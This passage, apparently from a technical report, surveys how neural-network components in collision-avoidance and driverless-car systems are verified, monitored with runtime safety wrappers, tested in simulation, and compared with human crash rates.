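*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft computers. To replace the table, engineers trained 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

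Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests couldn't rule out a wrong advisory in the untested encounters between them.

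The Reluplex program extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving sets of linear inequalities. It lets a node's values break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them as it goes, and splits a node into its two cases only after several repairs have failed. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to eliminate the rest.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. They proved for all 42 networks they checked that the system never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Reluplex also proved for 41 networks that "clear of conflict" gets a good enough score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, but it ran out of time on the other four. For one network, it found an input on which the advice disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain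 the network.

Writing the right property is hard, even for networks with five inputs that have plain physical meanings. The researchers expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scored advisory when the other aircraft was far away and slow, but Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advisory. The proofs also cover only the advice. To show that two aircraft will miss each other, engineers would need a further argument about how the aircraft move when they follow the advice.

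### What verification tools can prove in 2026

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams. The next year's report, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, counted eleven, and its results include these:

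| Network | Claim | Best tool's result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 weights each | The advice is right in given encounters | All 186 questions settled: 139 claims true, 47 false |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million weights | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 proved |
| Small object detector, 52 × 52 pixel images | At least one box still finds the object after slight pixel changes | 66 of 72 proved |
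| Indoor object classifiers | The label stays the same when the camera moves or turns very slightly | 93 of 100 proved, 6 refuted |
| Traffic sign readers | The label stays the same after slight pixel changes | None of 45 proved, 36 refuted |

The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. Three tools completed every check within the 116-second limit, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, often took about two seconds. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per network for the property about distant, slower aircraft. Speed matters because a proof applies to only one set of weights, so it must be redone after retraining. Engineers could repeat all 186 ACAS Xu checks in six hours at most, whereas replacing lost test mileage can take months.

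The VGG-16 network is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, so size alone no longer rules out proof. But the changes to the images are very small. In the indoor example, the camera might move by a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers in less than a millionth of a second.

The traffic sign results are less alarming than they look, because two of the three networks read about 95% of ordinary German test images correctly, and the tools found the altered images by searching for the most damaging combination of pixel changes. Fog or dirt would be unlikely to produce such a combination. Still, a developer using these networks couldn't argue that small changes to an image never matter.

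Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks may become less accurate. The competition included networks trained to classify small photographs into ten categories. When developers trained one design to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, it classified 84% of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer robust for 66%. When they trained it to withstand changes of up to 8/255, it classified 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer robust for 35%.

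Verification tools also contain mistakes. The organisers marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as wrong or missing a valid counterexample. The organisers often don't know the right answer in advance, so they may not notice a false proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, while a vehicle's computer rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a safety case that relies on one of these proofs also needs evidence that the tool is reliable.

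### Why "contains a pedestrian" is hard to prove

For ACAS Xu, an engineer can define "directly ahead" as a range of angles and distances. For a camera, the region X would have to contain every image that shows a pedestrian, and nobody can write this set as a condition on pixel values because of the semantic gap.

Researchers therefore start with one image that a person has labelled and allow each pixel to change by a small amount ε:

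|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The proof then covers an enormous number of images, but nearly all of them look the same to a person. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels may change from dark coat to bright pavement, which puts the new image far outside the region. A developer could prove the claim around a million labelled photographs and still have no proof that covers the next image of a pedestrian the system receives.

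Another approach uses a second network to define the region. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator draws road images from five numbers: the distance to a vehicle ahead and four more that vary the surroundings. The tools check whether another network estimates the distance correctly for every image generated from a given range of those numbers. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 questions, proving eight claims and refuting twelve. This approach is closer to what a driver cares about, since the region includes real changes in the scene. But the proof covers only images the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover trailers if the generator never learned to draw them.

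Experts at a 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, concluded that formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) are a poor fit for problems with so many dimensions. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report that the group thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible. The VGG-16 results suggest that the group was too pessimistic about network size. The group also objected that nobody has a systematic way to translate safety requirements into conditions on pixels, which is still true.

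The group was more hopeful about decision-making and path planning, where researchers had already had some success. A planner can work with positions, speeds and lane edges, and engineers can state its requirements in those terms. The group also recommended using formal methods to specify monitors and "safety wrappers" around learned components. Troubitsyna and colleagues warn that a proof still depends on its context. A proof that a planner keeps two metres from every cyclist on its list doesn't cover a cyclist missing from the list.

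### The Simplex arrangement

In a Simplex arrangement, which has nothing to do with the simplex method in Reluplex, engineers don't try to prove that the learned part is right. They pair it with a backup controller that is simple enough to verify and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. The cycle for a car might be:

1. The learned planner proposes the car's next movement.
2. The monitor calculates where the car would be at the next check if it followed the proposal, and whether the backup could still keep it safe from there.
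3. If the backup could, the car follows the proposal. If not, the backup takes over, in this case by braking hard.
4. The monitor returns control once the planner's proposals have been safe for a set time.

Suppose a car is travelling at v = 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary van. The monitor checks every T = 0.1 seconds, the brakes take t = 0.4 seconds to respond, and the car then slows by b = 6 metres per second squared. Engineers want it to stop at least m = 2 metres from the van. If the planner proposes to keep the same speed, the monitor allows this only while the gap g satisfies

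g ≥ v(T + t) + v²/2b + m = 7.5 + 18.75 + 2 = 28.25 metres

The car is allowed to continue when the gap is 30 metres, and again a tenth of a second later, when the gap is 28.5 metres. At the next check the gap is 27 metres, so the backup applies the brakes. The car travels 6 metres before the brakes respond and another 18.75 metres while slowing down, and it stops 2.25 metres from the van.

Engineers can prove that this works without knowing how the planner reached its decision. The monitor allows a movement only if the backup will still be able to stop the car afterwards, so braking is still a safe option at the next check, however bad the planner's new proposal is. The same argument applies at every later check. If the planner proposes to accelerate, the monitor must account for the higher speed and the extra distance.

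ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out an architecture of this kind for aviation. It offers checks during operation as an alternative to design-stage assurance for a function that is complex or unassured. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the idea to learned components, which may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture should stop that behavior from affecting safety. The scope of F3269 still requires the monitor and the backup to meet the level of design assurance set by the safety assessment.

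Simple monitors also suit some aircraft tasks. Suppose a small fixed-wing drone must stay inside a boundary on a map. At 20 metres per second and a bank angle of 30 degrees, it turns with a radius of about 71 metres. A monitor can compare the drone's satellite position with the boundary and start a turn while there are at least 71 metres left, plus a margin for wind and position error. The monitor doesn't need to interpret images, so engineers can assure it by conventional methods even if a neural network chooses the route.

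### Ice, snow and the braking rule

The proof for the car depends on its braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the road is wet and the car can manage only 3, the monitor still starts braking at 27 metres, and the car hits the van at about 36 km/h. The engineers could set b to 3 permanently, which would raise the required gap to 47 metres. Allowing for ice, with b equal to 1, would raise it to 122 metres and make the car almost unusable in a city.

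Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a widely discussed set of driving rules, has the same difficulty. RSS defines safe distances from worst-case assumptions about reaction times, acceleration and braking. When one car follows another vehicle, a simplified version of RSS reduces the required gap by the stopping distance of the vehicle in front. If both are travelling at 15 metres per second and the one in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the required gap in the example falls from 28.25 to about 14 metres. But the following car's safety then also depends on an assumption about how hard the vehicle in front can brake.

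In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to adjust the car's limits to the driving conditions. Every two seconds, a vision-language model examines the front camera's image and labels the road surface as dry, wet or snowy, along with the weather and lighting. A conventional program turns the labels into estimates of grip and visibility, and a controller that runs 20 times a second must stay within the resulting limits. In simulation, the car completed every trial, including those on snow and in rain at night.

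The approach is sensible, since a driver who sees snow ahead also slows down before reaching it. However, it puts a learned component inside the safeguard. If the model labels an icy road as dry, the controller can stay within every limit and still fail to stop the vehicle. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the label is right, so developers need the same kinds of evidence for the label as for a pedestrian detector.

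### What the monitor has to perceive

The braking rule also depends on the distance to the van. Radar can measure that distance without machine learning, but on a city street the monitor must also predict which objects will enter the car's path, which again requires learned perception.

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the paths planned by end-to-end driving systems, and reports simulation tests with three of them. The monitor uses an overhead map of nearby objects, which software derives from the car's cameras. It predicts every road user's movement over the next three seconds with simple equations and enlarges the predicted outlines to allow for error. If the car's outline overlaps another in enough recent predictions, a rule-based controller takes over, which can steer around obstacles as well as slow the car.

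ARGUS prevented 64% of the safety violations, so it is clearly useful, but a safety case can't rely mainly on a monitor that fails to prevent about a third of them. Its dependence on a camera-derived map is also a concern in real traffic. If low sun hides a cyclist from the cameras, both the planner and the monitor may miss the cyclist, and such correlated errors remove much of the protection that a second check should provide.

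Engineers can reduce this dependence by giving the monitor its own sensors. A monitor with a separate radar might stop the car for a large object directly ahead even if the cameras have missed it. It would be less useful for a child about to run out from between parked cars, because the child is not yet in the car's path. Since a simple monitor can protect well against some hazards and hardly at all against others, a safety case has to deal with each hazard separately.

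### Needless braking and unsafe stops

A monitor that brakes too easily also causes problems. If it makes 10 checks a second, it makes 360,000 in a ten-hour day. With a false alarm in only one check in 100,000, a taxi driving those hours would brake needlessly three or four times a day. Those stops could annoy passengers or cause rear-end collisions.

Wang and colleagues reduce false alarms by requiring several warnings before ARGUS takes over. ARGUS also ignores a predicted collision if the latest prediction puts it further away in time than the previous one did, since the planner may already be avoiding it. At 20 predictions a second, waiting for five warnings delays the takeover by a quarter of a second, during which the car in the braking example would travel almost 4 metres. Engineers would have to add that distance to the 28.25 metres, which would make the monitor intervene earlier.

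Because stopping can be dangerous, ARGUS treats a car that has stopped for no good reason as a hazard, and its backup controller tries to get the car moving again. This backup is much more complicated than a braking rule because it has to find a path around obstacles and choose a speed. Its developers therefore have more to verify, and they can't rely on the argument that braking is always available and safe. The problem is even harder for fixed-wing drones, which can't stop in the air. A drone's backup has to keep it flying until it finds somewhere safe to land.

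Two monitors can also interfere with each other. In *COSAFE*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe two driverless cars on conflicting paths at a junction without signals. Each car's monitor can prevent an immediate crash by taking over, but the cars may then wait for each other indefinitely. The paper proposes a roadside computer that receives both cars' plans and tells one to go and the other to yield. In simulated traffic, the system reduced safety violations by 88% on average. It needs reliable communication and equipment at the junction, and it can't direct pedestrians or human drivers, so it would supplement a car's own safeguards rather than replace them.

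### Dstl's advice and Waymo's validation layer

Dstl advises relying on non-AI safeguards where nobody can make a compelling case for the AI. This works well for the drone's boundary but does not cover many of the hazards on a street.

Waymo, by contrast, describes the independent validation layer on its cars as "AI-based". The layer blocks any proposed path that breaks a physical limit or traffic law or risks a collision. It uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

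An AI-based monitor can make distinctions that a braking rule can't. It could allow a car to pass a parked van but reject the same path if someone is opening the van's door. Its task is also easier than the planner's in one respect, because it only has to judge a path, while the planner has to find a good one. But engineers can't assure it the way they assure the simple monitor in a Simplex arrangement, because it raises the same problems of specification and testing as the planner it checks. Under the approach in F3269, which applies to aircraft and not to cars, ASTM would still expect the monitor to meet the assurance level that its role demands.

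A separate program may still receive the same information as the one it checks, which limits its independence. Waymo's layer uses the driving model's structured outputs, and if it relied on them alone, it could approve a path through a cyclist the model had missed. A layer that detected objects itself, from different sensors or with a network trained on different data, would be more likely to notice the cyclist. In its account, Waymo doesn't specify which of these arrangements it uses.

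Waymo could measure the layer's value by counting how many known dangerous paths it rejects and how many safe paths it rejects by mistake. The dangerous paths would need to include some where the main perception system has missed a person, since a layer that catches only bad planning doesn't address the hardest problem. Waymo's account of the layer includes no such figures, so the layer's existence is weak evidence that the car would be safe when the driving model is wrong.

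## Laboratory, simulation and track tests

Proofs and simple monitors deal only with dangers that engineers have written down. To look for others, developers put the system into difficult situations and watch what it does. A simulator can make a pedestrian step out a thousand times in an afternoon without hurting anyone, while a fleet on public roads might have to drive millions of kilometres to encounter as many. A track test uses the real car, including its sensors and brakes, but replaces the pedestrian with a dummy and covers far fewer scenes. The results are useful if the testers score the right behaviour and the car would behave the same way on the road.

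### Recorded driving and simulated driving

The cheapest test replays a recording of human driving. The model receives each recorded frame and proposes a path, and testers measure how far it is from the human's path. Engineers call this an open-loop test, because the model's proposals have no effect on the next frame. If the model proposes a path 20 centimetres too close to the kerb, the next frame still comes from where the human was driving, so the error can't build up. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as the model directs and generates the next frame from the new position.

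Guan and colleagues warn that open-loop scores often fail to measure progress along the route, collision avoidance or recovery from the model's own mistakes. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the driving model AutoVLA's pedestrian collision rate in closed-loop tests rose from 0.356 to 0.749 after extra open-loop training. Closed-loop training brought the rate down to 0.123. Another model in the study avoided collisions in 96.7% of its open-loop tests, but mainly because it kept stopping, and it made hardly any progress.

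### Seven driving models in changed scenes

A closed-loop test can still be too easy if the model has trained on the same scenes. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) presents 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other changes a single thing, such as the type of obstacle or the angle of a parked car. Any difference in the results should therefore come from that change.

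The researchers ran seven learned models three times each. On average, the success rate fell by 22.8% of its original value. These are the results for the four strongest models and a rule-based driver that served as a reference:

| Driver | What it receives | Success on ordinary routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
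| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based reference | Exact object positions from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The reference driver is not a fair comparison, because the researchers extended its rules to cover the new scenes. PlanT 2.0 is more informative because it has perfect information about where objects are. It still failed on 42% of the changed routes, so better detection alone would not solve the problem. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, PlanT's combined score fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than a blocked lane.

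In one of the deliberately deceptive changes, the researchers put a wall across the road, in most cases printed with a full-size picture of a road. The scores of all four models in the table fell from nearly full marks to zero. TransFuser++ failed too, although it uses lidar, which measures the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it. An extra sensor adds little protection if the network hasn't learned to act on its data.

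Altered stop signs had much less effect. Stickers, snow and other changes to the signs' surfaces made no difference to three of the four models. The fourth, SimLingo, still recognised the signs, but its rate of stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% because it stopped too far before the line, which CARLA counts as a violation.

These results date from April 2026, and newer systems do better. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the driving models unchanged and added a vision-language model, extra perception tools and a set of programmed driving skills. With one driving model, AutoMoT, the average success rate across ordinary and changed routes rose from 64% to 82% before the team adjusted anything for this benchmark. After the team revised the software using records of its failures on the benchmark, the rate reached 89% with AutoMoT and 96.5% with another model, BridgeDrive.

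The 82% is better evidence than the higher figures of how the system handles unfamiliar scenes, because the team had not yet seen how it failed on these routes. AutoMoT's driving score also rose from 79 to 92 on routes that the team had held back, so the later gains were not just memorisation. But on Longest6, a set of routes that the team never used for revisions, the final system scored only 52 out of 100, up from 25 for AutoMoT alone.

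### Cars that push through a blocked gap

CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and other violations. Suppose a gap between two parked cars is too narrow to pass through without a collision. A car that stops there, 40% of the way along the route, scores 40. A car that scrapes through and finishes the route scores 60, because the penalty for the collision multiplies its score by 0.6.

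Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, found that a driving system that crashes can score higher than one that stops safely. They moved two parked cars closer together in twelve steps, from a gap of 3.64 metres to none, and ran each system three times at every width. The four narrowest gaps were too tight for the test car. At those widths, SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 of its runs and averaged 52.2 points, while the three systems that stopped every time each averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

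BridgeDrive never stopped at a blocked gap either, and it pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres. Yet Huang and colleagues list its success rate on the Fail2Drive routes as 85%, even without their additions. A car can do well on a broad benchmark and still behave dangerously in ways that few of the routes reveal.

Bulat and colleagues propose a different measure, which averages the share of clean passes when there is room and the share of stops when there isn't. A car that always stops scores 0.5. TFv6, the best learned driver, scored 0.60, BridgeDrive scored 0.26 and the rule-based reference scored 0.74. Left turns across oncoming traffic caused much of the difficulty. TFv6 waited at only 6 of the 29 gaps that were too short, and most of the other learned drivers never waited. The measure depends on what counts as enough room, which the researchers set at 2.30 metres for a car 1.84 metres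 wide. When they relaxed that limit and varied the safety margin for turns, the best and worst drivers stayed the same.

### Bugs in Baidu Apollo's planner

Testers can search for problems more efficiently if they can read the planner's code. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's planner sorts traffic into 14 situations, such as following a lane or turning right at a traffic light, and runs a set sequence of steps for each. The researchers extracted the 80 possible transitions between situations from the code and combined them with 32 kinds of behaviour by other vehicles. Their program then repeatedly altered the other vehicles' movements, keeping the versions that came closest to causing problems.

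In 20,635 simulated tests of Apollo, the researchers found 520 cases in which the car crashed, got stuck or failed to complete its journey. They traced these to 15 root causes and wrote patches for four, after which the failures from those four causes disappeared without apparent side effects. Because the testing program was designed to find failures, the 2.5% failure rate in these tests is not an estimate of how often Apollo fails on the road.

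The tests exercised only 63% of the decision branches in the planner's code. Code coverage can't reveal gaps like this in the testing of a neural network. Apollo's developers can also trace a failure to a particular step and correct it. When a learned model fails on the changed CARLA routes, its developers may know little about the cause beyond the type of scene.

### How 99.5% can miss a 98% target

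A test score is an estimate, and the usual margin of error covers only part of its uncertainty. Suppose a learned component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, giving it a recall (the share of the objects present that it correctly identifies) of 99.5% against a target of 98%. With so many tests, the 95% confidence interval is only about 99.4% to 99.6%, so the component seems to meet the target easily.

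But some of the labels may be wrong, and the test images may not represent the road. In ten widely used test sets, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average. At that rate, 1,320 of the 40,000 labels would be wrong, more than six times the number of recorded failures.

To allow for such doubts, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, use subjective logic, which divides an assessment into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r passes and s failures, these are

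b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

For the 40,000 tests, u is only 0.00005. A companion paper, Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, explains how to discount a result that rests on doubtful data. If t is the testers' trust in the data, they multiply b and d by t and add whatever is left over to the uncertainty. The best estimate then treats half of the uncertainty as success:

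estimate = tb + ½(1 − tb − td)

If the testers set t at 98.5% to allow for label errors and doubts about how representative the tests are, the estimate falls to 98.76%, still above the 98% target. But the uncertainty grows to 0.015, about as much as 130 fully trusted tests would leave. The lower end of the confidence interval falls to about 96%, so the developers can't claim with 95% confidence that the component meets the target.

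Herd and Burton applied the method to a real network that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. Allowing for the small sample gave a cautious estimate of 95.6%. Allowing also for calibration (how well the network's confidence scores match its accuracy) lowered the estimate to 94%. If the images covered only 90% of the relevant combinations of conditions, it would fall to 70%.

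The method makes uncertainty explicit, but its result depends heavily on the value of t, which is partly a matter of judgement. In the example with 40,000 tests, raising the trust from 98.5% to 99.5% would lift the lower end of the interval to about 98.2%, and the component would pass. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further experiments must establish how well these intervals match real errors. Until then, the method is more useful for showing that a claim is overconfident than for proving that a modest claim is true.

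### Predicting failure in time to act

A car that can't avoid every failure would be safer if it could recognise danger a few seconds ahead and slow down. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) studies how to predict danger for machines that a neural network controls directly from camera images. A second set of networks uses the most recent frames to estimate the probability that the machine will stay safe over a given number of future frames. The researchers tested the method on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and physical miniature racing cars.

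For predictions far ahead, forecasting the coming scenes and then judging their safety worked better than judging safety directly from past images. Probabilities were also easier to get right than yes-or-no answers. Mao and colleagues adjusted the probabilities to match how often the machine stayed safe. If the predictor gives a 95% chance of safety on 1,000 occasions, the machine should stay safe on about 950 of them.

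A predictor with that kind of accuracy can still be badly wrong in particular conditions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 occasions are in rain and all 50 failures happen then. The predictor is right on average, but the true chance of safety in rain is only 50%. The statistical guarantee also assumes that future conditions resemble those used for the adjustment. When conditions changed, Mao and colleagues had the safety-judging network adapt to the new images without labels, which kept accuracy high and substantially reduced false positives. However, the adaptation works by reducing the uncertainty of the network's answers, and it can do this even when an answer is wrong.

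Another approach is to detect inputs that differ from the training data. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) recommends this kind of continuous checking because the data a car meets in operation can differ significantly from its development data. But a detector of this kind can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. It may flag a harmless bus because its colour is new, and it may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk who resembles the training data but is still hard to see. Developers therefore need to measure how many real failures the detector catches, how early it warns and how often its warnings are false.

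### How closely a simulator matches the road

A simulator can be wrong about the car, what its sensors detect, or how other people behave, and even small errors can matter. Suppose a simulated car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at 7 metres per second squared and stops 1 metre from an obstacle. If the real car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, it will hit the obstacle at about 16 km/h.

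Engineers can check a simulator by staging a simulated scenario on a track and comparing the car's path, speed and closest distance to the dummy in the two tests. They can also run the detector on a real image and a simulated copy and compare the results. For a safety case, the most important measure is how often the car passes in the simulator but fails on the track.

Suppose engineers run 200 scenarios both in a simulator and on a track, and the car fails 10 on the track. The simulator reproduces 6 of these failures and adds 2 that didn't happen on the track. The two methods agree on 97% of the scenarios, but the simulator misses 40% of the track failures. With only 10 failures, the true share it misses could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The comparison also leaves out scenarios too dangerous to stage on a track, which are a main reason for using a simulator.

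Recent experiments have run into more basic problems. Bulat and colleagues ran the same CARLA test twice with an identical command and got scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. They therefore repeat each test and treat each run as one sample. Seven of the 23 objects they wanted to place beside the road passed every check in advance but then tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road. Kim and colleagues couldn't test some of Apollo's transitions because the simulator's maps lacked information that the planner needs.

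None of these studies measured how often systems that pass in simulation fail on real roads. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for real-world robustness, and they do not claim that their results transfer directly to real driving. Calling it necessary seems too strong, since a car trained on real camera images might fail in CARLA only because the pictures look artificial. Simulated failures are best treated as leads to investigate in more realistic tests.

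Ullrich and colleagues recommend moving from simulation back to real-world testing in stages and using the results to improve both the simulator and the car. A track test can show whether the brakes and sensors perform as the simulator predicts. It shows less about how people behave, because a dummy on a rail doesn't react to the car as a pedestrian might, by hesitating, waving it on or changing direction.

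### Waymo's shared model for driver, simulator and critic

Waymo uses AI to build the tests as well as to drive. Its simulator can change the weather or time of day in a real scene in response to a written prompt, producing artificial camera and lidar data. The automated critic that flags poor driving also helps to check whether a correction has worked. The simulator and the critic share a foundation model with the driving system.

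If the driver, simulator and critic are all built on the same foundation model, they could share its blind spots. If the model had learned little about people in wheelchairs, the driver might predict their movements badly. The simulator might rarely generate them or might make them move unrealistically, and the critic might not flag that the car had passed too close. The driver would then get good test results because the tests shared its weakness.

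Suppose the driver mishandles one scene in 10,000 and the critic misses 5% of mistakes. If the critic's errors are unrelated to the driver's, one scene in 200,000 contains an undetected mistake. If the critic misses 60% of the driver's mistakes because the two have similar weaknesses, about one scene in 17,000 does.

In the CARLA experiments, two driving systems may have inherited a weakness from the rule-based reference driver whose demonstrations they learned from. Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine at the edge of the lane, leaving enough room to pass. The reference driver hit it in all 36 runs, and so did the two systems, TFv6 and BridgeDrive. HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20 of its 36 runs. These results don't prove that the demonstrations were the cause, since SimLingo also hit the machine every time. A reference driver is also a poor check on whether a test is passable, because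 relying on this one would have led the researchers to label an open lane as blocked.

Waymo has practical reasons for sharing the model among the driver, simulator and critic. The model's readable outputs make large-scale simulation efficient and give the critic something definite to check. The company says that developing the three together creates a "continuous virtuous cycle", in which the critic finds weaknesses, the driver trains on better alternatives and the simulator tests the result.

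Waymo's driver, simulator and critic share a foundation model, but they aren't identical. Further training changes a model's weights, so the critic may learn to detect things the driver misses. A critic that works from a complete record can also use later events, such as a cyclist swerving to avoid the car. But Ullrich and colleagues point out that further training makes earlier checks of the original model obsolete. Waymo therefore can't validate the foundation model once and assume the results hold for all three.

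Real events provide a check that doesn't depend on the shared model. A collision happens whether or not the critic would have flagged it, and human reviewers can examine it. The simulated comparison with an attentive human driver, described earlier, also gives Waymo a performance standard that doesn't come from the critic, although it still depends on the simulator being realistic. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace fully autonomous driving on real roads. That driving exposes the public to any remaining blind spots, and rare ones can appear only after a very long distance has been driven.

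Waymo could look for shared blind spots before release by collecting real failures that people identified without the critic's help, including some from other companies' cars. It could then measure how many the simulator reproduces and how many the critic flags. Waymo's description of the system includes no such results, so outsiders can't tell how much independent evidence the simulator and critic add.

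## Crash rates of driverless cars on public roads

A driving model and its tests may share blind spots, and crash records avoid this problem. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle. That is enough to compare their rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers, but not their rate of fatal crashes.

Most of the evidence comes from three analyses of Waymo's fleet. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the 56.7 million miles driven to January 2025, and its authors work for Waymo. Waymo applies the same method to newer data on a public data hub, whose latest release runs to June 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers the 50 million miles that Waymo drove from 2021 to 2024. It was written for the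 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

| Analysis | Outcome | Fewer crashes per mile than human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
| | Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | 91% | 76–98% |
| Waymo's data hub | Any reported injury | 82% | 79–85% |
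| | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 77–85% |
| | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crashes that a person would probably report to police | 68% | 60–75% |
| | Injury | 81% | 68–89% |

The hub's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected for human drivers, and 3 serious crashes, compared with 58. The hub intervals in the table follow from these counts if the human rate is exactly right, so they allow for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark. The three analyses share many of the same crashes and all depend on Waymo's mileage, so their agreement is mainly a check on their methods.

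Kusano and colleagues sorted crashes into eleven types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. On the hub, the smallest improvement is in front-to-rear injury crashes, which fell by 48% and make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. Other drivers caused most of the front-to-rear crashes in the IIHS data. Waymo counts all such crashes regardless of blame, which is sensible because a car that brakes needlessly can be hit from behind without being legally at fault.

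### The human benchmark

Researchers calculate the human crash rate by dividing the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by an estimate of the miles people drove. This rate is easily confused with the number of crashes per mile, which is lower because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022, Americans drove an estimated 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure because a company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. A fleet with an exactly average record would look nearly 80% worse than average if it were compared with the 1.9 figure.

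Human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo corrects for this by raising its human benchmark for injury crashes by about 47%. It does not correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

The human benchmark must also reflect the roads the driverless cars use. All three analyses leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven little or not at all. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) gives human freeway crash rates for later use. Waymo also weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, this raised the estimated human crash rate by over 30% after the commercial launch, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues).

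Comparing driverless cars with a mismatched benchmark can reverse the result. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College reported that Waymo had serious crashes at 1.5 times the rate of New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Nessen (2026) reported in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* that they had compared 3 Waymo crashes nationwide with 16 in the city's fleet. The researchers also estimated that for-hire drivers were 14 times safer than typical drivers. City Journal pointed out that the figure for all drivers came from a broad formula that includes concussions and fractures, while the for-hire figure came from a different agency's records. By August the researchers had retracted the analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions.

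### From 1,692 crash records to 64 crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, the order covered almost any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, an incident that few human drivers would report to the police.

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, weren't crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, and two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, leaving 736.

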